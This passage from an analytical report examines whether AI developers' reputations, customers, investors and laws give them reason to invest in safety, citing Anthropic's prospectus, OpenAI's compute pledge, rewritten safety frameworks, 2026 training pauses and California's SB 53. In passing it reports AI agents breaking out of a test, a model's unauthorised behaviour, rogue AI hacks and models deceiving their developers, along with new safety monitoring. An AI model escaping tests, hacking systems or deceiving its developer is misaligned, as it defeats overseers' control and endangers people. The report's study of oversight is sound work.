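Customers seem to have moved some spending within a single quarter, which can happen even if switching costs tie them to a developer. A business that has built its software around one developer's model can leave that software alone and use another developer for its next project. Switching costs then protect a developer's existing sales but not its growth, and for firms growing this fast, most of next year's revenue is still open to competition. A developer with a damaged reputation would lose that revenue gradually as new projects went elsewhere, and one quarter's figures would show little of the loss.

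A few large customers could punish a developer more effectively than millions of small ones. Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a small number of customers and distributors, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and has told investors that losing even one could hurt it, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Such customers have staff who can read a system card and lawyers who can demand information it leaves out. But they also have interests other than safety. SpaceX owns a competing AI developer, xAI, so its decision to stay or leave may have nothing to do with safety.

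### Would customers use better information?

Customers may do little about safety because they don't know much about it. A 2026 experiment tested what people do when they learn more about the quality of AI systems. It builds on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones (lemons) and so pay only an average price, which leads the owners of good cars to stop selling.

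In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people each make thirty decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Participants earned money for correct answers and learned after every decision whether the answer had been right.

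Some groups saw only the systems' names. Under partial disclosure, participants also saw each system's accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. This resembles a developer publishing an impressive benchmark result without disclosing how the model performs elsewhere. Full disclosure added a score for training data quality, which exposed the lemons with high accuracy scores. Only a group facing nine lemons got full disclosure.

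The researchers assumed that a person working alone would be right about 55 per cent of the time. Their design implies the following success rates for someone who always used an AI system.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Picking at random | Picking one with a high accuracy score | Picking a good one under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

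Erlei and colleagues found that partial disclosure did not significantly change how often people delegated, whatever the number of lemons. This included the case with six lemons, where the accuracy score should have changed whether people used AI at all. Disclosure did lead participants to avoid lemons more often, and in each block of ten decisions they got about 1.2 more answers right with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons the gain was about 0.3 and statistically insignificant.

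Full disclosure raised the number of right answers by about 30 per cent, compared with no disclosure. Participants delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right nine times out of ten. As a result, they each got nearly five fewer answers right over the thirty decisions than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. The group had only 30 members, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the finding that participants delegated too little.

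Disclosure would win a careful developer customers from careless competitors, which strengthens its incentive to invest in safety, but it might not win over people who avoid AI altogether. The experiment could not show whether sellers would respond by improving their products, because the sellers were simulated and the price was fixed. Reputations also could not form, because a new set of systems replaced the old one after every decision.

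The results from the groups without disclosure are more worrying. Participants picked lemons about as often as chance would predict, overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. They improved little over thirty rounds, even though they saw wrong answers immediately, lost money on them and faced lemons that failed 85 per cent of the time. Customers of real AI developers would learn even less from harms that are rare and happen to other people.

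### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors have a stronger reason than customers to study a developer's safety record, because a scandal would reduce the value of their investment. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, whose brand depends on safety, published its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential investors. It first sold shares to the public that November.

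In the earlier draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic called building trustworthy AI a collective responsibility and said it believed "that the market will reward it". It also told investors that the returns on its safety investment are unclear, and that safety must share limited funds with computing power and expensive staff. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research.

Neither the company's claim that its distinctive policy is profitable nor its warning about uncertain returns is good evidence about what the market will do. A company selling shares has an incentive to make such a claim, and its lawyers have an incentive to list whatever might go wrong, since investors who lose money may sue over a risk that was left out. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, and the warning would probably be there even if the managers were confident.

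By the unraveling argument, a firm that spends more on safety than its rivals should publish the amount if investors care about it. Anthropic seems the firm most likely to do so, but it has not published a figure. This is what one would expect if investors don't value safety spending, though there are other explanations. The figure might help competitors, and Delaney and colleagues found that safety work is hard to separate from the rest of AI development. Whatever the reason, shareholders can't compare developers' spending, so safety investment is a credence quality for them, as it is for customers.

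After reading Anthropic's public filing closely, Zvi thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety so that it would look as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised more on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business pressure.

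Shareholders have little power to hold him to either version. According to Zvi, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside investors can't replace the managers if safety slips, and can't make them cut safety to raise profits, so their only option is to sell their shares.

### What the share price can tell us

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time of the July break-in, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted. Anthropic listed on 19 November, and an approximate test came on 30 November, when it postponed training its next model until at least January to meet safety goals and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent. That added about $190 billion to its market value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German report for investors.

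The market's reaction does not clearly show that investors rewarded safety, because the shares joined a major stock index on the same day, which obliged funds that track the index to buy them. There were also reports of a coming announcement about encryption and rumours of strong sales in November. Another German report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), treats the safety explanation as an interpretation that outsiders cannot prove. Amodei also stressed that no incident lay behind the postponement, so the episode tests whether investors reward caution, not whether they punish failure.

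Anthropic's share price was also too volatile for a modest effect to show. The shares sold for $83 at the offering, reached $115.10 on the first day, fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November (finanzen.at, *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?*, 2026). On 24 November they dropped by as much as 13 per cent for no clear reason (Inquisitr, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). In such a week, a 3 per cent fall caused by a safety scandal would be indistinguishable from the other movements. But at Anthropic's size, 3 per cent is more than $40 billion, which would seriously deter managers if they could foresee it.

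The rise is evidence against the fear that investors would dump a company for slowing down. They may have disliked the delay, but if so, other things that day pleased them more. OpenAI's experience is about as inconclusive. A few months after the break-in, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but nobody knows what it would have been worth without the break-in.

### Shared blame

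Anthropic also warned investors in its public filing that a significant safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions that a coalition of advocacy organisations is already suing Anthropic together with other AI developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

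We can work out roughly how shared blame weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose that an incident costs the industry *D* in lost trust, that a share *f* of the damage sticks to the firm responsible, and that the rest spreads across all developers in proportion to their market shares. A firm with market share *s* then bears

*D* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*)

of the damage it causes. If *f* is 0.4, a firm with a quarter of the market bears 55 per cent and its rivals bear the other 45. A firm with half the market bears 70 per cent, and a newcomer with 1 per cent bears about 41. So shared blame weakens every developer's incentive, but it weakens the leader's least, which is one reason to expect an established firm to be more careful than a new one.

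Shared blame does more harm through the incidents a firm cannot prevent. If a rival's accident can drive away a developer's customers no matter how careful it has been, the premium it hopes to protect becomes less certain. This has the same kind of effect as *h*, the yearly chance of losing the market anyway, which raised the premium from 40 to 150 in the earlier table.

### Harm too large to pay for

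The largest harms would exceed what any developer could pay. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it may be unable to insure itself adequately, and that perhaps not even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by Zvi's account, and its share sale was expected to bring in about $79 billion more. But it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

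A company can lose at most its entire value, which for Anthropic was about $1.4 trillion at the end of November. If a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. Anthropic's own expected loss is at most $1.4 billion a year, so it would refuse to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though society would gain five times that amount. This assumes that the managers care only about the company's value, and Amodei's promise is a claim that they also care about other things.

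A start-up worth $10 billion would have much less reason to reduce the same risk, because its expected loss is only $10 million a year. Success therefore makes a developer more careful about catastrophes by giving it more to lose, whatever its effect on care over smaller harms. But success can also make a developer less careful, because a government is more likely to rescue a company that much of the economy depends on. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the temptation to take risks when a government may come to the rescue.

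Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers), that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to inspect their safety work. If Anthropic is right about how little insurers can cover, a mutual could not pay for the worst cases either, and would be useful mostly for the inspections.

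## Have AI developers cut safety effort as they became established?

To show that a trusted developer has cut its safety effort, researchers would need to track the same measure, defined in the same way, over the years in which its reputation grew. They could measure its safety spending, the number of its safety staff, the share of its computing power used for safety, the length of its testing or its record of keeping safety promises.

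No such series exists for any AI developer. The public has single figures, promises and press reports about different companies at different times.

| Measure | What the public has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Nothing from Anthropic, which left the amount out of its prospectus | Any figure at all |
| Staff | News of resignations and transfers | The number of safety staff at two dates |
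| Computing power | One week's share at Anthropic and an old promise from OpenAI | A second measurement |
| Testing time | Press reports about a few models | A record for every release |
| Promises | One scoring of 16 companies and a watchdog's list of breaches | A repeat of the scoring and a list of promises kept |

### One week in July

The share of computing power used for safety work comes closest to a real measurement of safety effort. About 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The week was 13–20 July, and the safety work included alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender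 el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic considers the 6 per cent conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

The figure covers only research and leaves out the computing power used to serve customers, so it is hard to compare with proposed standards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring developers to use a minimum share of all their computing power for safety, for example 25 per cent, verified by auditors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical developer under no limits that uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capability research. If Anthropic resembled that developer, safety would take about 4 per cent of its total, and the suggested minimum would be about six times as high.

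A developer can put substantial effort into safety while using only a small share of its computing power on it. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a very large model. A team could spend months studying how a model deceives its users, with few expenses besides salaries.

The 6 per cent share could also rise without anyone giving safety a higher priority. Soni reports that safety took 12 per cent of the computing power in research that AI carried out itself. If AI agents directed a quarter of Anthropic's research computing that week, safety must have received 4 per cent of the rest. If agents later directed half and neither rate changed, the overall share would reach 8 per cent.

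A change of definition could move the figure even further. If work that serves both safety and capabilities takes another 10 per cent of research computing, Anthropic could report 16 per cent next year by counting that work as safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that the boundary is too fuzzy for any perfect classification. Because their definition is meant for limiting capability research, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than let a company evade the limit by relabelling. Anthropic's counting rule leans the same way, which is to its credit, but its figures will be comparable from year to year only if it keeps the rule.

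Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the numbers as a snapshot that outside evaluators will help to monitor. The company expects they would shift if developers coordinated on slowing down, which suggests that competition affects them now. It also intends to publish such measures regularly, so a series may begin in July 2026. Because Anthropic was already trusted by then, the new figures can't show whether it gave safety a larger share when few people had heard of it.

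### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. It pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves.

That wording committed OpenAI to a fixed amount of computing power rather than a lasting share. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, the promise covered 20. If it later had 1,000 units, it could keep the promise by devoting 2 per cent of them to safety, down from 20 per cent.

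The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. That month Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team's computing allocation had never come close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

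In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This pledge is no longer limited to the computing OpenAI had in 2023, but it also lets the company count a lot of work that the original team was not doing, such as training a chatbot to refuse abusive requests. Neither version of the pledge came with accounts that an outsider could check.

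Of all the evidence, this episode looks most like a company neglecting safety after becoming famous. OpenAI made the promise only about seven months after releasing ChatGPT, and the alleged refusals came as its reputation was rising fastest. But its need for chips to serve customers and its rivalry with other developers were growing just as fast. Leike's account doesn't settle whether a manager who turned down the safety team's request felt secure or was desperate for chips to train the next model.

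Anthropic's 6 per cent and OpenAI's 20 per cent do not show that Anthropic does less on safety, because the first is a measurement, the second is a promise, and they are percentages of different totals.

### A falling share and a falling total

People may disagree about whether developers have cut safety effort because some look at safety's share of research and others at the total amount. Suppose a developer used 100 units of computing power for research last year, 10 of them for safety, and uses 300 this year, 18 of them for safety. Safety's share has fallen from 10 to 6 per cent, but the amount has grown by 80 per cent.

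The amount of safety effort matters more for work of a fixed size. Checking whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, takes about the same effort whether the developer's research budget is large or small. The share of research devoted to safety matters more if every advance in capability creates new faults to find, because safety work then has to grow with capability research.

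Research has been growing quickly. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate of AI's contribution as 80 per cent but thinks the figure should be below half, because a company has good reason to buy more computing power for researchers who become more productive.

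Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the computing power for experiments. If both double, progress doubles. Now suppose that safety research follows the same formula (nobody has shown that it does), and that a company doubles its safety labour but leaves safety's computing power unchanged. Safety research then speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, while capability research runs twice as fast. The company has cut nothing and has hired or automated a good deal, yet its safety work falls further behind each month.

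This gives a third possible explanation for any sign of neglect, besides a secure reputation and competition with rivals. Safety effort may have held steady or even increased while the risk grew faster.

Staff counts have a similar problem. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, a safety team that shrank from 100 people to 50 but used agents at that rate would do the work of 205 people. An agent's day is surely worth less on some tasks, and perhaps much less on judging whether another agent is lying, but headcount alone would still mislead.

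The public evidence on staff is mostly about departures. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in February 2026 when several researchers who worked on safeguards at leading AI companies publicly quit. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Under Mailath and Samuelson's theory, customers have a reason to take such departures seriously. But nobody outside the companies knows how many safety researchers joined in the same months, or whether safety researchers left at a higher rate than product engineers.

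### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on product safety, security and public trust, and Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company let outsiders attack its models to find faults and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator.

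OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and eleven scored zero.

The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. One would not expect the best-known developers to score highest if trusted companies neglected their promises. However, the indicators measure what a company publishes, and large companies have staff to write reports. Wang and colleagues warn that a zero may mean only that they found no evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company might have good reason to keep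 its defences against theft secret. Some commitments also suit some of the companies poorly, since several of the sixteen largely don't develop models.

The scores describe one date, so they don't show whether OpenAI's 83 per cent was an improvement or a decline from the year before. Repeating the study every year with the same 30 indicators would produce the nearest thing to a time series on whether companies keep their promises, though it would still measure disclosure better than effort.

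### Rules that developers rewrote

Developers have also changed their safety frameworks, and these changes can be traced because the old versions remain public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Gallagher collects Anthropic's reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think Anthropic had given in to it.

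Karnofsky's argument resembles Polinsky and Shavell's point about compulsory disclosure. If a company must stop when it finds a danger, it has a reason not to find one. Removing that requirement could lead it to test more honestly, but would also remove its reason to fear a bad result. Which effect is larger depends on what the company does when its tests find a danger, and the new policy leaves more of that to the company's judgment.

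Kaplan gave rivals as the reason. He did not suggest that customers would trust Anthropic whatever it promised. A company relying on its reputation would be unlikely to say so, but his explanation agrees with a 2024 forecast by Hermle and Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes. They argued that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't accept limits that lower returns.

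OpenAI's rules also allow for the same pressure. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced another revision, this time in response to danger from its own models.

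### Shorter tests and late reports

Reports of hurried testing concern individual models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 for six months said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

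Both sides could be right. A computer can repeat ten thousand known attacks overnight, but people took two months to think of a new one. The time between finishing a model and releasing it would be a misleading measure of safety effort unless we also knew how testers used that time.

Some reports on models arrived late or covered a different model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. It had described the first release as experimental. Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model,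 and later said Google had done additional tests and found it safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think users had already been talking to that model before it was announced.

The dispute over OpenAI also dates from February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to count as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend. OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the wording clear.

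xAI set a limit in August 2025 that left less room for argument. It would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Within a week it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and explained that the limit did not cover models for coding. A later model came in at 49 per cent, just under the limit.

These breaches occurred at developers with different reputations. Google is among the oldest names in the industry, while xAI is a newcomer that few people associate with caution, and xAI's breach was the clearest of the three. That looks more like the effect of shared pressure than of complacency among trusted companies. But Gallagher's organisation looks for breaches, so its list omits releases where a developer followed its rules, and a breach at a trusted company is more likely to attract attention.

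Occasionally a developer does more safety work despite commercial pressure. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was ready to launch, rivals were about to launch theirs, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg, reports that he delayed the launch for nearly a week of further tests, which showed that the model was less dangerous than feared.

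This case resembles the imaginary developer whose safety staff ask for four more weeks, except that here the staff got their tests. Amodei agreed to them while his company's standing was rising quickly, even though customers would not have noticed if he had refused. But the example covers a single week at a company whose founders say they started it to develop AI responsibly, and it became public through interviews that flattered him.

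Testing time per model can shrink even if a company puts as much total work into safety as before. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that revenue depends on new models and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. If a safety team that spent 26 weeks a year testing one model had to test six in the same time, each would get a little over four weeks. Customers may assume that the sixth model was tested as carefully as the first.

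### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 the two leading developers both gave up development time for safety, which hurts them more than any other form of safety investment. OpenAI acted first. In August it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, attributes the decision to two events: OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July, and on 7 August the company found that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own framework. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

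OpenAI also introduced new monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20 per cent OpenAI promised in 2023. If the monitoring covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5 per cent to the total cost. Even so, the expense is recurring, and OpenAI has promised to bear it without raising prices.

On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Less than two months later, Zvi's *AI #196* noted the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales from its best model while competitors were selling theirs. It may have released the successor so quickly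 because it had fixed the fault, or because it had lost patience.

Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down, but in September Amodei called for the whole industry to do so. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists two new Claude models released within ten days of each other, a new ChatGPT interface and a Google workplace agent, all between late September and 8 October, after the heads of the four companies had publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. At least one of these releases was a smaller and cheaper model, which is weak evidence of how fast the most capable systems were advancing.

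Then on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei (2026) announced the change in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to WPXI, Amodei said that the delay would last longer if the work was not good enough by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in general releases of new advanced models. That would cost revenue at once, whereas a delay in pretraining costs revenue months later.

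Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

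The transfers are stronger evidence than the delay, because outsiders have only Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. A company can announce a delay that it needed anyway, perhaps because chips arrived late. Taking senior engineers off the next model is a real sacrifice whatever the schedule, and rivals who try to hire them would soon find out if the company had not moved them. But if Anthropic had to find another 100 people and fix 18,000 faults to meet its new standard, its earlier effort was well below what it now thinks the next model requires.

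Zvi is more critical in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. He also writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given outside evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. In *AI #197* he writes that OpenAI is allowing at least some form of evaluators inside the company.

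More effort does not guarantee better work, either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey in the report had too small a sample and offered little evidence about the overall risk. The weakness is at least visible, because Anthropic published the report and METR could criticise it. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of an annual series, includes a chapter on the technical problems of AI safety, but the company wrote the assessment itself, and only the commentary from its own trust is separate from management.

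### Complacency, racing or rising risk

If a secure reputation were making developers careless, they should become more careful after a public failure of their own. OpenAI did slow down within weeks of the break-in, but the alarming test of Astra came in the same weeks, so the company may have been reacting to the danger rather than the damage to its reputation. Anthropic's behavior fits the explanation less well. It delayed its next model around the time of the largest share offering on record, when investors were eager to buy and a company relying on its reputation would have felt safest.

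A race between developers explains why they rewrote their rules, since Kaplan and OpenAI both cited competitors. It does not easily explain why OpenAI stopped while Anthropic carried on and Meta sped up, or why Anthropic later delayed without waiting for an agreement. Gan's model allows for some of this, because in it a developer in a race still suffers part of the harm from a catastrophe and will slow down once the danger is large enough.

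Rising risk best explains the events of 2026. Both companies said that more capable models needed a higher standard, and both added people, monitoring or time. Rising risk explains the earlier cases less well. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI's safety team ran short of computing power in 2024 because the risks had grown. Companies also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since it lets them admit that their safeguards are inadequate without admitting that they ever cut them.

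The evidence so far suggests that developers weakened several promises between 2024 and early 2026, and that two of the most established developers then spent visibly more on safety. It gives no good reason to think that trust caused the weakening. Four kinds of data would distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Data for each developer | Secure reputation | Race | Risk outgrowing steady effort |
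|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power for safety | Drifts down as uneventful years pass | Drops when a rival closes in | Stays level or rises |
| Safety's share of research computing | Falls | Falls when a rival closes in | Falls while the total holds up |
| Tests before each release | Fewer tests, even when no rival is near | Tests dropped close to a rival's launch | As many tests, but more unclear or alarming results |
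| Newcomers with similar models | Cut less than trusted firms | Cut about as much | Have the same shortfall |

To collect the data on computing power, Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job run on their chips, recording the hours it used, the kind of work, the person who started it and the model involved. Auditors would check the entries, and each company would publish its totals by category. Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough for their purpose of verifying a large cut in capability research, such as from 66 per cent of computing power to 20. It would be too crude for safety budgets of the size that Anthropic reported. If the error were six percentage points of total computing power, a developer could abolish its safety research without the auditors being sure that it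 had done so.

The companies probably already hold much of the missing data. Their job logs, payrolls and release calendars record who worked on what and how many days passed between the end of training and the launch. An evaluator with the access that Amodei promised could apply one definition of safety work to those records from 2022 onwards. This would cover the years in which OpenAI and Anthropic became established, which measurements starting in 2026 would miss.

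## What must AI developers disclose by law, and does it reach their incentives?

None of the main AI safety laws requires developers to publish their job logs and payroll, which could show an evaluator whether they had cut their safety effort. The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union deal mostly with safety plans, test results and accidents. Such laws can strengthen a firm's incentive to invest in safety only if the firm has to test, outsiders can believe the results, and a bad result harms the firm.

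### California: a duty to keep one's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are firms that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

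Such a firm must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. The framework must describe how the firm decides whether a model is dangerous and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the firm must publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework and their results, which it can include in a system card.

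SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish but doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a developer that promises more has more legal obligations. For example, a firm that skips testing a model for help with biological weapons breaks the law if its framework promises that test for every model, but not if it promises only a review by senior staff. A firm can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

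A firm can also keep its more ambitious promises separate from its legal compliance framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later, it changed the voluntary policy to drop its commitment to pause.

Much of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose never reaches customers. Developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027 the office will publish only anonymous totals.

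Anonymous totals could weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. In the earlier formula for shared blame, a developer with a quarter of the market bears 55 per cent of the lost trust it causes when 40 per cent of the damage falls on the responsible firm alone. If nobody knows which firm was responsible, all the damage is shared, and the developer bears only its market share of 25 per cent. Customers might still learn the firm's name from a victim or a journalist, and the officials who read the reports will know it.

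Developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, not test results. A newcomer can therefore withhold its test results even if its model is as capable as an established firm's. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the lighter rules also apply to small companies at the frontier.

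SB 53 strengthens one assumption behind the unraveling argument, that firms can stay silent but can't lie. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. If a company skips a promised test, an employee is probably the person most likely to expose it, because the law does not require an outside audit.

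Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the law foundational but limited. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face six months later, apparently because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Most kinds of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill that the governor vetoed, called the omission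 a mistake.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A firm already under investigation loses little by accepting a duty to report, and gains if its rivals have to report too.

### New York and Illinois

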